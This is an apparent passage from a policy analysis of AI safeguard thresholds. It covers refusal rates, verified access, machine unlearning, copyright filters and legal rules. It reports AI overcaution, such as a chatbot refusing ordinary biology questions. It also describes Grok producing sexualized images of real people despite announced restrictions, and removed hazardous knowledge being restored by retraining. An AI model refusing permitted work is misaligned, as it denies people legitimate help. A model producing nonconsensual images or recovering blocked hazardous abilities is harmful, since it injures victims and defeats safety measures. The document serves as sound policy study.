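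One question and one grader can't establish a refusal rate, but the episode shows a limit on what any single company's threshold can achieve. Readers usually can't get a figure elsewhere if the Census Bureau withholds it, but if one chatbot declines an ordinary question, another may answer it. The first company then loses a customer, and its refusal protects nobody. The case for strict thresholds is much stronger for abilities that only the most advanced models have, and Anthropic defends its own thresholds on that basis.

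### Verified access

Anthropic verifies the identity of professionals whose work its safeguards block, then relaxes the safeguards for them. Its Cyber Verification Program gives defensive security teams models with weaker cybersecurity safeguards. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, opens Mythos 5.1 to professional biology research and keeps the other safeguards in place. According to its more recent *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic also offers vetted organizations a newer model and lets security teams apply for advanced capabilities on several others. Governments can push for such arrangements too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

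The arithmetic supports this approach. Suppose that working scientists sent 20,000 of the 29,970 harmless requests that the stricter threshold blocked, but only 5 of the 990 harmful ones. Exempting them would restore 4,000 useful answers for every harmful request let through, compared with about 624 if everyone went back to the looser threshold. But this calculation treats all harmful requests alike. A trained biologist with a laboratory could do far more damage with a forbidden answer than a curious teenager, so those five requests might matter more than all the other harmful ones.

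Verification also works best for people with institutional backing. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it was available only to a set of US organizations, but the question that Opus 5.5 refused came from a biologist at the University of Birmingham in England. A student, a retired doctor or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for them. The Census Bureau's secure data centers are also less suited to people without an institution.

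### Comparing the two approaches

The Chinese and Anthropic refusal rates are hard to compare because they are measured on different kinds of questions. The Chinese standard allows a chatbot to refuse 5 percent of the questions it should answer, in a test that concentrates on sensitive subjects. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05 percent on live requests, most of which no classifier would flag. At launch, Fable 5 intervened in less than 5 percent of sessions but in all fifteen questions on high-school biology. That version would have failed a rule like China's if the rule had covered biology and set a separate 5 percent limit for each subject. The actual Chinese test pools its subjects, so a chatbot could refuse most questions about one of them and still pass.

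A lawmaker who wants to protect particular users should therefore prefer a fixed test to an average over live traffic, as long as the test reports each subject separately. A fixed test also lets officials compare companies and retest the same company. But companies can train for it, because they will know the kinds of questions in advance, and under the Chinese standard they may well have written the questions themselves.

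Live traffic is harder to prepare for, and it shows how much inconvenience real users face, but only the company can see it. When outsiders test a private setting, their results can also go out of date because, as seconds0 warned, a developer can retune a classifier without changing the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* adds that in some of Anthropic's own applications, evaluators had to search separate logs to tell which answers came from Fable 5 and which came from the weaker model used in its place.

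One advantage of private settings is that developers can change them quickly. Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguard within two months of launch. An agency would probably have taken longer to correct the original refusal rate if it had been written into a regulation. The same speed let the company tighten its cybersecurity safeguard within weeks when the government objected, without a hearing or a published number. Programmers learned how the new setting affected them only when it began to interrupt their work.

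## Unlearning: removing data or knowledge from a trained model

When a classifier blocks a request, the model behind it can usually still produce the answer. Someone may obtain that answer by getting around the classifier or by running an open-weight model without one. Unlearning changes the trained model itself so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or knowledge. It is the AI safeguard closest to differential privacy because one version of it also has an epsilon parameter.

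People want unlearning for two different purposes. Bob might ask a company to remove his old forum posts from its chatbot because he never agreed to their use. A government might want the same chatbot to be unable to help anyone make a nerve agent. The company could in principle list Bob's posts and remove them, but it could not list everything that would help someone make a nerve agent. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing all of it would go too far.

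### Exact unlearning and certified removal

The surest way to remove Bob's posts is to delete them from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is called exact unlearning. A developer that plans ahead can reduce the retraining this takes. For example, it might split the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers. Removing Bob's posts would then mean retraining only the model that used them. But Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot apply such schemes afterwards to a model they trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3.

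Retraining a large model every time somebody asks would be extremely expensive. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, worked out how a developer could adjust the existing model instead and still prove something about the result. Their standard, certified removal, requires that

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\text{the model after removing Bob's record is in } T]}{\Pr[\text{a model trained without Bob's record is in } T]} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

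for every set *T* of possible models, every training dataset and every record in it. Retraining from scratch gives an epsilon of zero. At ε = 0.1, no model can be more than about 1.1 times as likely to come out of the removal procedure as out of retraining, so somebody who examines the model can learn very little about whether Bob's record was ever there.

Certified removal uses nearly the same inequality as the census, with models in place of tables, except that both models it compares are supposed to be free of Bob's record.

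An adjusted model can be close to the retrained one and still reveal something about the removed data. Suppose a simple model gives each word a weight, and Bob was the only person in the training data to use the word "zymurgy". A model retrained without his record would give that word a weight of exactly zero. If the removal procedure instead cuts the weight from 0.8 to 0.001, the adjusted model's predictions will be almost the same as the retrained model's, but anyone who looks at the weights can tell that somebody used the word.

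Guo and colleagues therefore use noise to hide the traces that remain after removal. During training, the developer adds a random term to the quantity being minimized, which shifts all the weights slightly. When Bob asks for removal, the developer estimates how the weights would have differed without his record and changes them in a single step. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error. The noise must be proportional to that limit divided by ε, much like the noise for a census count. For ordinary least-squares regression, the standard way of fitting a line to data, the single step is exact, so the developer needs no noise and ε is zero.

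The developer also has something like a privacy-loss budget. It chooses the noise before anyone asks for removal, and each removal can add as much error as the last. If one removal has an epsilon of 0.1, ten removals have an epsilon of 1 and forty have an epsilon of 4, at which the ratio can reach 55. If Bob wrote 200 posts and the developer removed them one by one, his posts alone would bring epsilon to 20, slightly more than the total for the 2020 redistricting data. At some point the developer has to retrain and start again. *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that retrains whenever the possible error passes a preset limit.

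A model trained with differential privacy meets the standard for a single removal without any adjustment, because it never depended much on any one record. The company could therefore leave the model unchanged after Bob's request, which is mathematically sound but might not satisfy him. Guo and colleagues report that most such models lose a lot of accuracy even when epsilon is large. Certified removal is a compromise between that loss and the computation needed to retrain.

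Later versions have more settings. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) requires the inequality to hold only for a set of datasets with a total probability of at least 1 − φ, and only when the developer removes no more than a fixed number of records. A company that advertised an epsilon of 1 under this definition would also have to disclose φ and the maximum number of removals for the figure to be meaningful, just as the Census Bureau's epsilon of 19.61 meant little without its delta.

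### Why large language models are harder

The proof by Guo and colleagues covers simple linear models, whose training error is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing Bob's record moves that point slightly, and one step nearly reaches the new one. A language model's training error has many low points, and chance partly determines where training ends. According to Bogen and colleagues, two models trained on the same data may answer the same prompt quite differently. The definition of certified removal allows for chance because it compares probabilities, but without a single lowest point, nobody can use the proof's method to calculate where a retrained language model would have ended up.

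The calculation would also be too large to carry out. It uses a table with one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 1,000 weights needs a million entries. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so its table would need nearly 8 trillion trillion entries.

Even with a perfect method, someone would have to decide what to remove. The Census Bureau had one record for Bob, but a chatbot's training data might contain his posts, other people's quotations from them and a local news story about him. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures where the person is in the background. An epsilon for removing one record is a poor measure of Bob's protection if the developer has missed half his records.

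Even perfect removal of the data would not address all of Bob's concerns. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer retrains a model without a person's records, and a user then types in that person's address and some demographic details. The model combines these with what it learned from similar people and correctly infers the person's health status. This resembles Alice's guess that Bob from Montana is White, which differential privacy doesn't prevent either.

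The same thing happens with pictures. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed images. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but did include people's own photographs, such as snapshots from Disney World. When Bogen and colleagues asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a recognizable one.

### Leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

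In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published an unusually direct test of how much an ability depends on particular training material. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier reports that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, but kept the general programming tasks.

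It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's results:

| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
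| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The released model, trained without the security material, fails 19 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent for the version trained with it. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points, and leaving out the security material reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The rest presumably came from general programming skill, since someone who understands a program well enough to repair it already knows most of what they need to break it.

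For this extra training, Moonshot achieved the same result as exact unlearning, because the released model never trained on the removed material. The model could therefore have a certificate with an epsilon of zero for that material and still score 81 percent. Certified removal limits how much a model depends on particular records, but an ability can survive the removal of the records that seem most relevant to it.

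According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what AI can do in hacking, rather than to get a low score. Moonshot said the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The cut put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it. Staying within what existing models can do is a reasonable goal for one company, but if every developer measures itself against its rivals, the acceptable level will rise with each release.

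The test was Moonshot's own, and outsiders can download the released model but not the version trained with the security material. The comparison also does not show whether removing that material made the model less useful to ordinary programmers. Moonshot reports that the released model solved 65.7 percent of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, close to the 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring any loss would require the other version's score on the same test.

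### Approximate methods and their scores

Moonshot could leave material out because it had not finished training. A developer with a finished model usually turns to approximate unlearning, which changes the model without retraining it. The certified methods are also approximate, but most approximate methods for language models come with no proof. Typically the developer trains the model further to do badly on examples of the unwanted material while still doing well on other examples. The setting the developer can adjust is the balance between these two goals.

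Researchers score the result on both goals. For dangerous knowledge they often use WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber risks, and for retained usefulness they use tests of general ability. Suppose a model gave these results on questions with four choices each:

| | Dangerous subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% correct | 75% correct |
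| Gentle setting | 50% correct | 74% correct |
| Harsh setting | 27% correct | 60% correct |

The harsh setting's score of 27 percent on the dangerous questions is close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so this setting seems to have removed nearly all the dangerous knowledge, along with a good deal that nobody meant to remove. A score of 5 percent would be a worse result, because a model can avoid the right answer that consistently only if it can still identify it.

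The right target is also unclear. If a model trained without any weapons material would still score 40 percent from its knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, the harsh setting has removed too much. Finding out its score would require training that model, which approximate methods are supposed to avoid.

A low score on such a test is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers have restored supposedly removed knowledge about biological hazards by training a model further on unrelated, harmless material. They also object that multiple-choice questions don't test what happens when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt and asks the model to reason about it. They doubt that most of these methods should count as unlearning, because the methods make certain answers less likely but don't demonstrably remove the information from the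 model.

The Census Bureau's own attack tests had the same weakness, but differential privacy also gave the Bureau a proven limit on privacy loss. Approximate unlearning provides no such limit for a language model, so a developer who uses it has to rely on tests alone.

### Erasure duties and deletion orders

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers often assume that this right also covers models trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues say this is still disputed. Article 17 doesn't mention epsilon, retraining or any test of whether someone's data has been removed from a model.

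In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national data protection authorities, explained in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. This matters to developers because the GDPR does not apply to running a model if doing so involves no personal data. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting the personal data of anyone in the training data, or of obtaining it through queries, must be "insignificant", given all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use.

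The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". It names differential privacy as a useful technique but suggests no epsilon. It offers an optional list of attacks that developers could test against, including reconstruction, but warns that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It also lets authorities expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download.

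The opinion is useful because it covers the risk to any person, so a developer can't rely on a low average that hides a few badly exposed people. But the word "insignificant" leaves each authority to choose its own limit, much as "can be identified" left the Census Bureau to choose epsilon.

The opinion mentions unlearning only as an extra measure that developers may take. For example, they could let people report that a chatbot has repeated their data, and then look for a technique to stop it. If a developer trained the model unlawfully, authorities can impose much stronger measures. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, lists fines, temporary limits on using the data, erasure of some or all of the dataset, and orders to retrain the model.

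Courts have sometimes accepted less than erasure. In 2019, the EU's highest court let Google hide search results about a person in EU countries without deleting the underlying information. Google's measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users there from finding the links. Because the ruling defined the required strength in words, a court would have to decide how much discouragement was serious.

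The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided questions of degree by ordering companies to delete whole models. Its order against Everalbum, which ran the photo app Ever, covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The law firm Mintz reports that Everalbum had ninety days to delete them and told the FTC in January 2022 that it had. The FTC's proposed settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition, quoted by Mintz (2024), used similar wording. CyberScoop traces the remedy to a 2019 case against the data firm Cambridge Analytica.

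| | What it demands | Strength | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 17 | Erasure of a person's data | Not specified for models | None |
| EDPB opinion | A low chance of getting personal data out of a model, if the developer calls it anonymous | "Insignificant" | A list of possible attacks, all optional |
| FTC's Everalbum order | Deletion of every model built even partly with the data | Total | No technical test, since the whole model goes |

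The FTC's approach is the easiest to enforce, because a company has either deleted a model or kept it. It also applies regardless of privacy risk. Everalbum would have had to delete even a model trained with a very small epsilon, which would reveal almost nothing about any user. EPIC, a privacy group, explains that the purpose is to stop companies from profiting from data they obtained illegally. Applied literally to a large chatbot, the same wording could require a company to destroy a model worth billions of dollars because of a few thousand photographs. That would deter careless data collection, but a regulator might well hesitate to order it. Certified removal would be a natural compromise if it worked on such models.

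### Is unlearning worth requiring?

Bogen and colleagues, who include the census ethnographer danah boyd, warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". A model may still produce outputs that resemble the data removed from it, and blocking those outputs leaves the data in the model. Neither approach can control what people do with a harmless-looking answer, such as a description of a textbook chemical reaction that might be the missing step in a dangerous recipe. Bogen and colleagues expect little technical improvement soon, and recommend that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts rather than demand perfect results.

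Their argument is persuasive against laws that promise to remove an ability, but weaker against laws about consent. If Bob objects only to the company's use of his posts, retraining without them gives him what he asked for, even if the chatbot can still guess things about him. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may be enough in such cases. Guo and colleagues go a little further and suggest that people who ask for removal may be content with something less strict than certified removal.

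Partially removing an ability can also be useful when the alternatives are worse. A company can put classifiers around a chatbot it runs itself, but once it releases an open-weight model, it can't force people who download the model to keep the classifiers, and it can't recall the model. Leaving material out of training is one of the few protections that remain in every copy. Even so, an 81 percent success rate on real software flaws would reassure few of the people who maintain that software.

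A regulator that asks for reasonable efforts needs some way to tell a serious attempt from a token one. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the comparison that Moonshot did, with scores for the model trained with and without the dangerous material. Adding a test of ordinary usefulness would show how much usefulness the model lost through the removal. The comparison would be expensive because it requires training at least part of the model twice, and a developer that wrote its own test could choose one that made its method look good. But it would give regulators a measured effect to judge, which they don't get from the EDPB's term "insignificant" or a promise of best efforts.

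## Output filters ordered by legislatures, courts and regulators

A developer that can't remove a song or an ability from its model can still add an output filter, which blocks or alters some of the model's output before the user sees it. A filter doesn't require retraining, but it works only while the developer itself runs the model. Companies mostly choose their own thresholds for refusing requests, but legislatures, courts and regulators have imposed several filters on content and defined the required strength in very different ways.

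### Match length, closeness and categories

A filter against copying compares a text with a collection of protected works. Its simplest setting is match length, the number of words or characters in a row that a text may share with a protected work before the filter blocks it. Suppose a protected song has 200 words and a chatbot produces these four texts:

| Text | Longest run of words shared with the song | Share of the song reproduced |
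|---|---|---|
| The full lyrics | 200 words | 100% |
| The lyrics with every tenth word changed | 9 words | 90% |
| A review that quotes one line | 9 words | 4.5% |
| An original poem that happens to share a stock phrase | 5 words | 2.5% |

A filter that blocks matches of 12 or more consecutive words stops only the full lyrics. Lowering the threshold to 8 words also stops the disguised copy, but it blocks the review too. No threshold can separate those two texts, because the longest match in each is nine words. A filter that measures closeness, such as the share of the song reproduced, can separate them. With a limit of 50 percent, it would stop both copies and let the review and the poem through. But the same limit would let through 40 percent of a novel and block someone who quoted one line of a two-line poem.

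Image filters, like refusals, usually rely on a classifier and a threshold. The developer also chooses which categories to cover. A classifier trained to recognize nudity may give a low score to a picture of a real woman in a transparent bikini, and a stricter threshold may block medical drawings before it blocks that picture.

*Uploadfilter* (2020), a German article on the technology and law of filtering, considers how the right settings could take account of rightsholders, users and platforms. Germany wrote some of those settings into a statute in 2021.

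### Germany's 160 characters

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes platforms like YouTube liable for what their users upload, unless they try to obtain licenses and block unlicensed works. It also forbids them to block lawful uploads. *FAQ zum Gesetz zur Anpassung des Urheberrechts* (2021), a guide to the German law, compares satisfying both demands to squaring the circle. These rules were written for uploads by people, but a filter can compare a chatbot's text with protected works in the same way.

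The first draft, from June 2020, created a new copyright exception for short non-commercial uses. Wolters Kluwer's *In copyright reform, Germany wants to avoid over-blocking* describes it as an attempt to protect memes, which supporters of the directive had promised not to ban. The limits then changed:

| | June 2020 draft | Internal draft, November 2020 | Government draft, February 2021 | Law of May 2021 |
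|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Sound | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Text | 1,000 characters | 1,000 characters | 160 characters | 160 characters |
| Image | 250 kilobytes | 250 kilobytes | 125 kilobytes | 125 kilobytes |
| Status of a short use | Lawful | Presumed lawful | Presumed lawful | Presumed lawful |

The government weakened the protection in two steps. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Urheberrechts* (Bundesregierung, November 23, 2020) had a presumption that a rightsholder could challenge in place of the exception, but kept the original numbers. The government cut the numbers in the following ten weeks.

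The film and music industries had fiercely opposed the exception, as the law professor Grünberger told NJW, a German law journal. COMMUNIA (2021), a group that campaigns for users' rights, blames the text limit on "massive pressure from press publishers". The digital rights group EFF also thought the draft favored press publishers. Both groups opposed the change, so they are not neutral, but their account fits the size of the cuts. The government cut the text limit by 84 percent, the image limit by half, and the film and sound limits by only a quarter.

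Some rightsholders did not want strict limits. Performers often gain from wide use of their work, and the platform has to pay for uses it leaves online under the presumption. At an event reported by COMMUNIA, the performers' representative, Xavier Blanc, called the proposal "impressive in its ambition" but worried about how the thresholds would work in practice.

Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Grundrechtsschutz im UrhDaG* (2021), a civil rights group's evidence to the German parliament, shows that the German limit of 160 characters is too short even for the directive's own name, which has 220. The group also cites a British government estimate that the average press quotation is 50 words, or about 300 characters. At that ratio, the German limit allows about 27 words. Ministry officials said that spaces would not count, which would raise it to about 32, but the law doesn't mention spaces.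 The image limit of 125 kilobytes is vaguer still, because file size depends on resolution and compression, and a user can often get a whole photograph under the limit by saving it at lower quality.

### How the German presumption works

The law sets three conditions, according to the full text published by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany (*Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz*, 2021). The upload must contain less than half of the other person's work, although it can include a whole picture. It must combine the borrowed part with other content. The use must also either stay within the short limits and earn little or no money, or be marked by the user as legally allowed, for example as a quotation or parody.

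Suppose a user uploads a review of a four-minute song, and the record company has asked the platform to block the song. If the review plays 12 seconds of it, the platform must leave the review online. If it plays 30 seconds, the platform must first tell the user about the blocking request and let them mark the use as a quotation. Once the user does, the review stays up. In both cases the platform informs the record company, which can complain. An impartial person, not a program, must then decide the complaint within a week.

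Users can borrow up to 160 characters of text without marking it, and longer quotations are still possible. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte warned that a filter could, without human review, block any upload containing a longer excerpt, which overstates the danger for ordinary quotations. Its better example is the directive's name, which is 220 characters long. Someone who types the name isn't borrowing anybody's work and so has no exception to claim, but a filter may still match it to a newspaper article that contains it.

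The limit of half a work probably causes more trouble, because marking the upload doesn't help. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte gives the example of the Marsh family, who sang about Covid vaccinations to the whole tune of Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah". A filter could block the parody, and the family would have to complain to get it back. A video with a complete song playing in the background has the same problem, even when copyright law treats the music as incidental. Hospital staff who bought a license for their dance to "Jerusalema" could also have their video blocked, because users can mark only uses that a statute permits, not licensed ones.

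Later changes gave some rightsholders faster remedies. A trusted rightsholder can have an upload blocked immediately if a person has checked it and it is doing serious economic harm. For live sports and the first showing of a film, rightsholders can ask the platform to ignore the presumption until the broadcast ends.

The industry association Bitkom (2021) said that platforms could not technically carry out the rules on monitoring, blocking and complaints. According to the FAQ, software can check the conditions for the presumption. Software can easily measure 15 seconds, but it is much harder for it to judge whether a user earns significant money or has really combined a clip with something else.

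A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls the German limits "a rule rather than a standard". That description fits the limit on blocking, because the law fixes a threshold below which a platform can't block uploads automatically. But the law doesn't set a percentage of infringing uploads that the filter must catch. It only requires the platform to do its best to catch them, by high industry standards and in proportion to its size and costs. The Chinese test for chatbots sets a rate for both errors, blocking wrongly and failing to block.

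The German law is better at bringing mistakes to light. The platform must tell users when it blocks their uploads, and tell rightsholders when an upload stays online because its use of their work is presumed lawful. It must also give researchers data on its blocking unless its own interests outweigh theirs. Users' associations can sue a platform that repeatedly blocks lawful uploads, and rightsholders who repeatedly claim works they don't own temporarily lose access to the blocking procedure. The platform generally doesn't owe damages for wrongly deciding a complaint in the user's favor, which removes an incentive to side with the rightsholder when unsure.

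Even so, many users may not complain. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte points out that users face a powerful company and an uncertain result, and that a week's delay can make a topical video worthless. The number of complaints would therefore understate how often the filter was wrong.

### Poland's challenge

While Germany was writing its law, Poland was asking the EU's highest court to strike down the filtering duty in Article 17. Poland objected that algorithms would block lawful uploads before anyone had seen them, according to paragraphs of the judgment quoted in IPPT's *CJEU*. Poland could sue before a filter had harmed anyone because EU member states can challenge EU legislation directly. Alabama had no comparable right when it sued over the census.

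The court rejected the challenge on April 26, 2022, but accepted Poland's premise that platforms have to filter. The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes that the court found no valid alternative to automatic tools currently seemed to exist. EFF adds that the judges considered such filtering an interference with freedom of expression but found the safeguards in Article 17 adequate.

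The main safeguard is the duty to keep lawful uploads available. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in its press release that this duty rules out measures "which filter and block lawful content when uploading". It also repeated an earlier warning about filters that might not "distinguish adequately" between lawful and unlawful content.

These two statements could require different filters. Suppose users upload 10 million items a day, of which 100,000 are unlawful. A filter that catches 99 percent of the unlawful items and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the lawful ones would correctly block 99,000 items a day and wrongly block 9,900. It would fail if platforms must never block lawful content, but it might pass if they only have to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, since ten of every eleven items it blocks are unlawful.

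The court therefore required a result without setting a number. The ruling helps users, because a platform can't defend a filter by pointing only to the infringements it stops. But a platform choosing a threshold would find Germany's 15-second figure more useful in practice, however arbitrary it is.

### The Concord agreement

In October 2023, Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement over song lyrics, listing 500 songs as examples. They asked for an injunction that would, among other things, require the company to keep its existing measures to stop its Claude models from reproducing lyrics. The two sides settled that part of the request, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement on January 2, 2025.

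The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) calls these measures "Guardrails". Anthropic must keep them on its current models and products, and consistently apply guardrails to the input and output text of new ones. It can change them as long as the changes "do not materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails".

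The agreement doesn't describe how or how well the guardrails work, and it contains no match length, block rate or test. Suppose they stopped 98 of every 100 attempts to extract lyrics in January 2025 and 95 of every 100 a year later. Anthropic could say that the success rate had fallen by only three points, while the publishers could say that failures had more than doubled. A court would have trouble settling the dispute even if both sides accepted those figures, and there would be no figure for January 2025 unless somebody had tested the guardrails then.

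The publishers can enforce the agreement without a rate, though. While the lawsuit continues, they can write to Anthropic whenever they think the guardrails aren't protecting their lyrics. Anthropic must investigate promptly and reply in detail, saying when and how it will fix the problem or stating clearly that it won't. The publishers can also ask the court to step in quickly. They know their own songs and can test Claude themselves, so they are well placed to find a filter that is too loose.

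Nobody has a similar right to complain that the guardrails are too strict. If Claude refuses to quote one line of a song for a student's essay, the student can't complain under the agreement because they aren't a party to it, and the publishers have no reason to object. Anthropic can therefore make the guardrails stricter without breaching the agreement, but may be called back to court if it loosens them. The agreement protects the guardrails' existing level of performance but contains no measure of it.

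Both sides welcomed the agreement. Universal said it was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims about Claude's outputs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*. The agreement rules out that reading by stating that nothing in it is an admission of liability. Anthropic said in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute* that it already had many processes to prevent infringement and that signing was consistent with those priorities. Anthropic's account is more plausible, because the company promised only to continue what it was doing.

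The agreement left open whether Anthropic could train future models on the lyrics. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that on March 26, 2025, the court dismissed the publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for its users' infringement and had removed copyright information, but allowed them to try again. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the publishers had not shown that any user had generated copies of their lyrics, or that Anthropic had reason to know of it.

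The publishers then used the guardrails as evidence in their amended complaint, arguing that these measures let Anthropic analyze users' prompts and Claude's answers, and so alerted it to copied lyrics. Loeb & Loeb report that by October 2025 the court had found these allegations sufficient for the contributory infringement claim to proceed. The publishers still had to prove them.

The reasoning is fair to the publishers, since a company that detects copying can hardly claim it didn't know. But it could also discourage companies from keeping good records. If a filter logs every match, a regulator can calculate how often it works, but a plaintiff can also use the log to show what the company knew. Lawmakers who want companies to measure their filters' performance may have to protect them from some of the legal risk of keeping those records.

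### GEMA v. OpenAI and the EU code

In November 2025, a Munich court went further than the Concord agreement in a case GEMA brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court ruled that this output infringed copyright and that OpenAI, not the user, was responsible for it. It also ruled that the model had memorized the lyrics and that storing them in its weights was itself unlawful copying.

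An output filter can't fix the second problem, because the lyrics would still be in the model. To comply fully, a developer would need a license, a retrained model or a reliable method of unlearning. The ruling required a result, and GEMA could easily test part of that result by asking the chatbot for the lyrics, but checking what remained in the weights would be far harder.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires less of its signatories. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. They also promise to prohibit infringing uses in their terms and to give rightsholders a way to complain. The chapter sets no match length or success rate, so each signatory decides how strict its filter will be. As under the Concord agreement, the complaints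 procedure is for rightsholders, not for users whose lawful requests the filter blocks.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. Around the beginning of 2026, users of X, its social network, began asking its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Several authorities responded within weeks:

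| Authority | Action in January 2026 | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| India's IT ministry | Ordered X to act and report back within 72 hours | Removal of unlawful images and a review of Grok's safeguards |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked access to Grok | Effective safeguards before they would restore access |
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X | Compliance with duties to assess risks and protect users from illegal content |
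| California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | An end to the creation and distribution of illegal sexual images |
| European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X | Proper assessment and reduction of the risks from Grok |

California demanded a result, while Ofcom and the Commission were examining whether X had made the effort the law requires. None of these authorities specified a classifier score or a maximum failure rate. That is understandable for images of children, since no regulator would want to announce that a small failure rate was acceptable, but any real filter has one, even if nobody publishes it.

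X's first step was to allow only paying subscribers to generate images in public replies. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not make the filter stricter. In mid-January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images where they were illegal. This changed the categories the filter covered and made its strength depend on the user's location.

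Reuters journalists tested the change by giving Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues. In their first round, it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, even though the journalists often told it that the person had not consented. The test was small and the journalists chose the prompts, so 82 percent can't be taken as the failure rate for all users, but the test did show that the announced restriction was easy to get around. The company had said what kind of images it would block, but only an outside test showed how many still got through.

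The original failure was unusually visible because Grok had posted the images publicly, where the victims could see them. If a chatbot produces the same picture in a private conversation, the person in it may never find out. Outsiders also can't freely test the worst category, sexual images of children, because creating them is a crime in many countries, even to test a filter. A filter that is too strict is harder to notice than one that is too loose. It could stop a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue, but none of the authorities asked X to measure that kind of harm.

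The UK government responded by bringing into force an offense of creating intimate images of adults without their consent, or asking someone else to create them. It also said it would ban tools designed to undress people in photographs. These measures prohibit making certain images and supplying certain products, but they don't limit how often the filter on a general image model may fail.

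## Who sets the number in law

The authorities that pursued X over Grok's images never said how often its filter could fail, so the company still had to choose a setting. A law that requires an adjustable safeguard can assign this choice in several ways, which differ in who has the information, how the setting changes and who takes the blame:

| What the law does | Examples | Who knows what the setting does | How the setting changes | Who takes the blame for a bad one |
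|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the number | Germany's 160 characters, India's draft label rule | Everyone knows the number, but mainly the platforms see its effects | Lawmakers or ministers amend the rule | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Leaves it to an agency or standards body | Epsilon until 2026, China's refusal rates | The agency, if it can measure the effects | The agency decides again | The agency |
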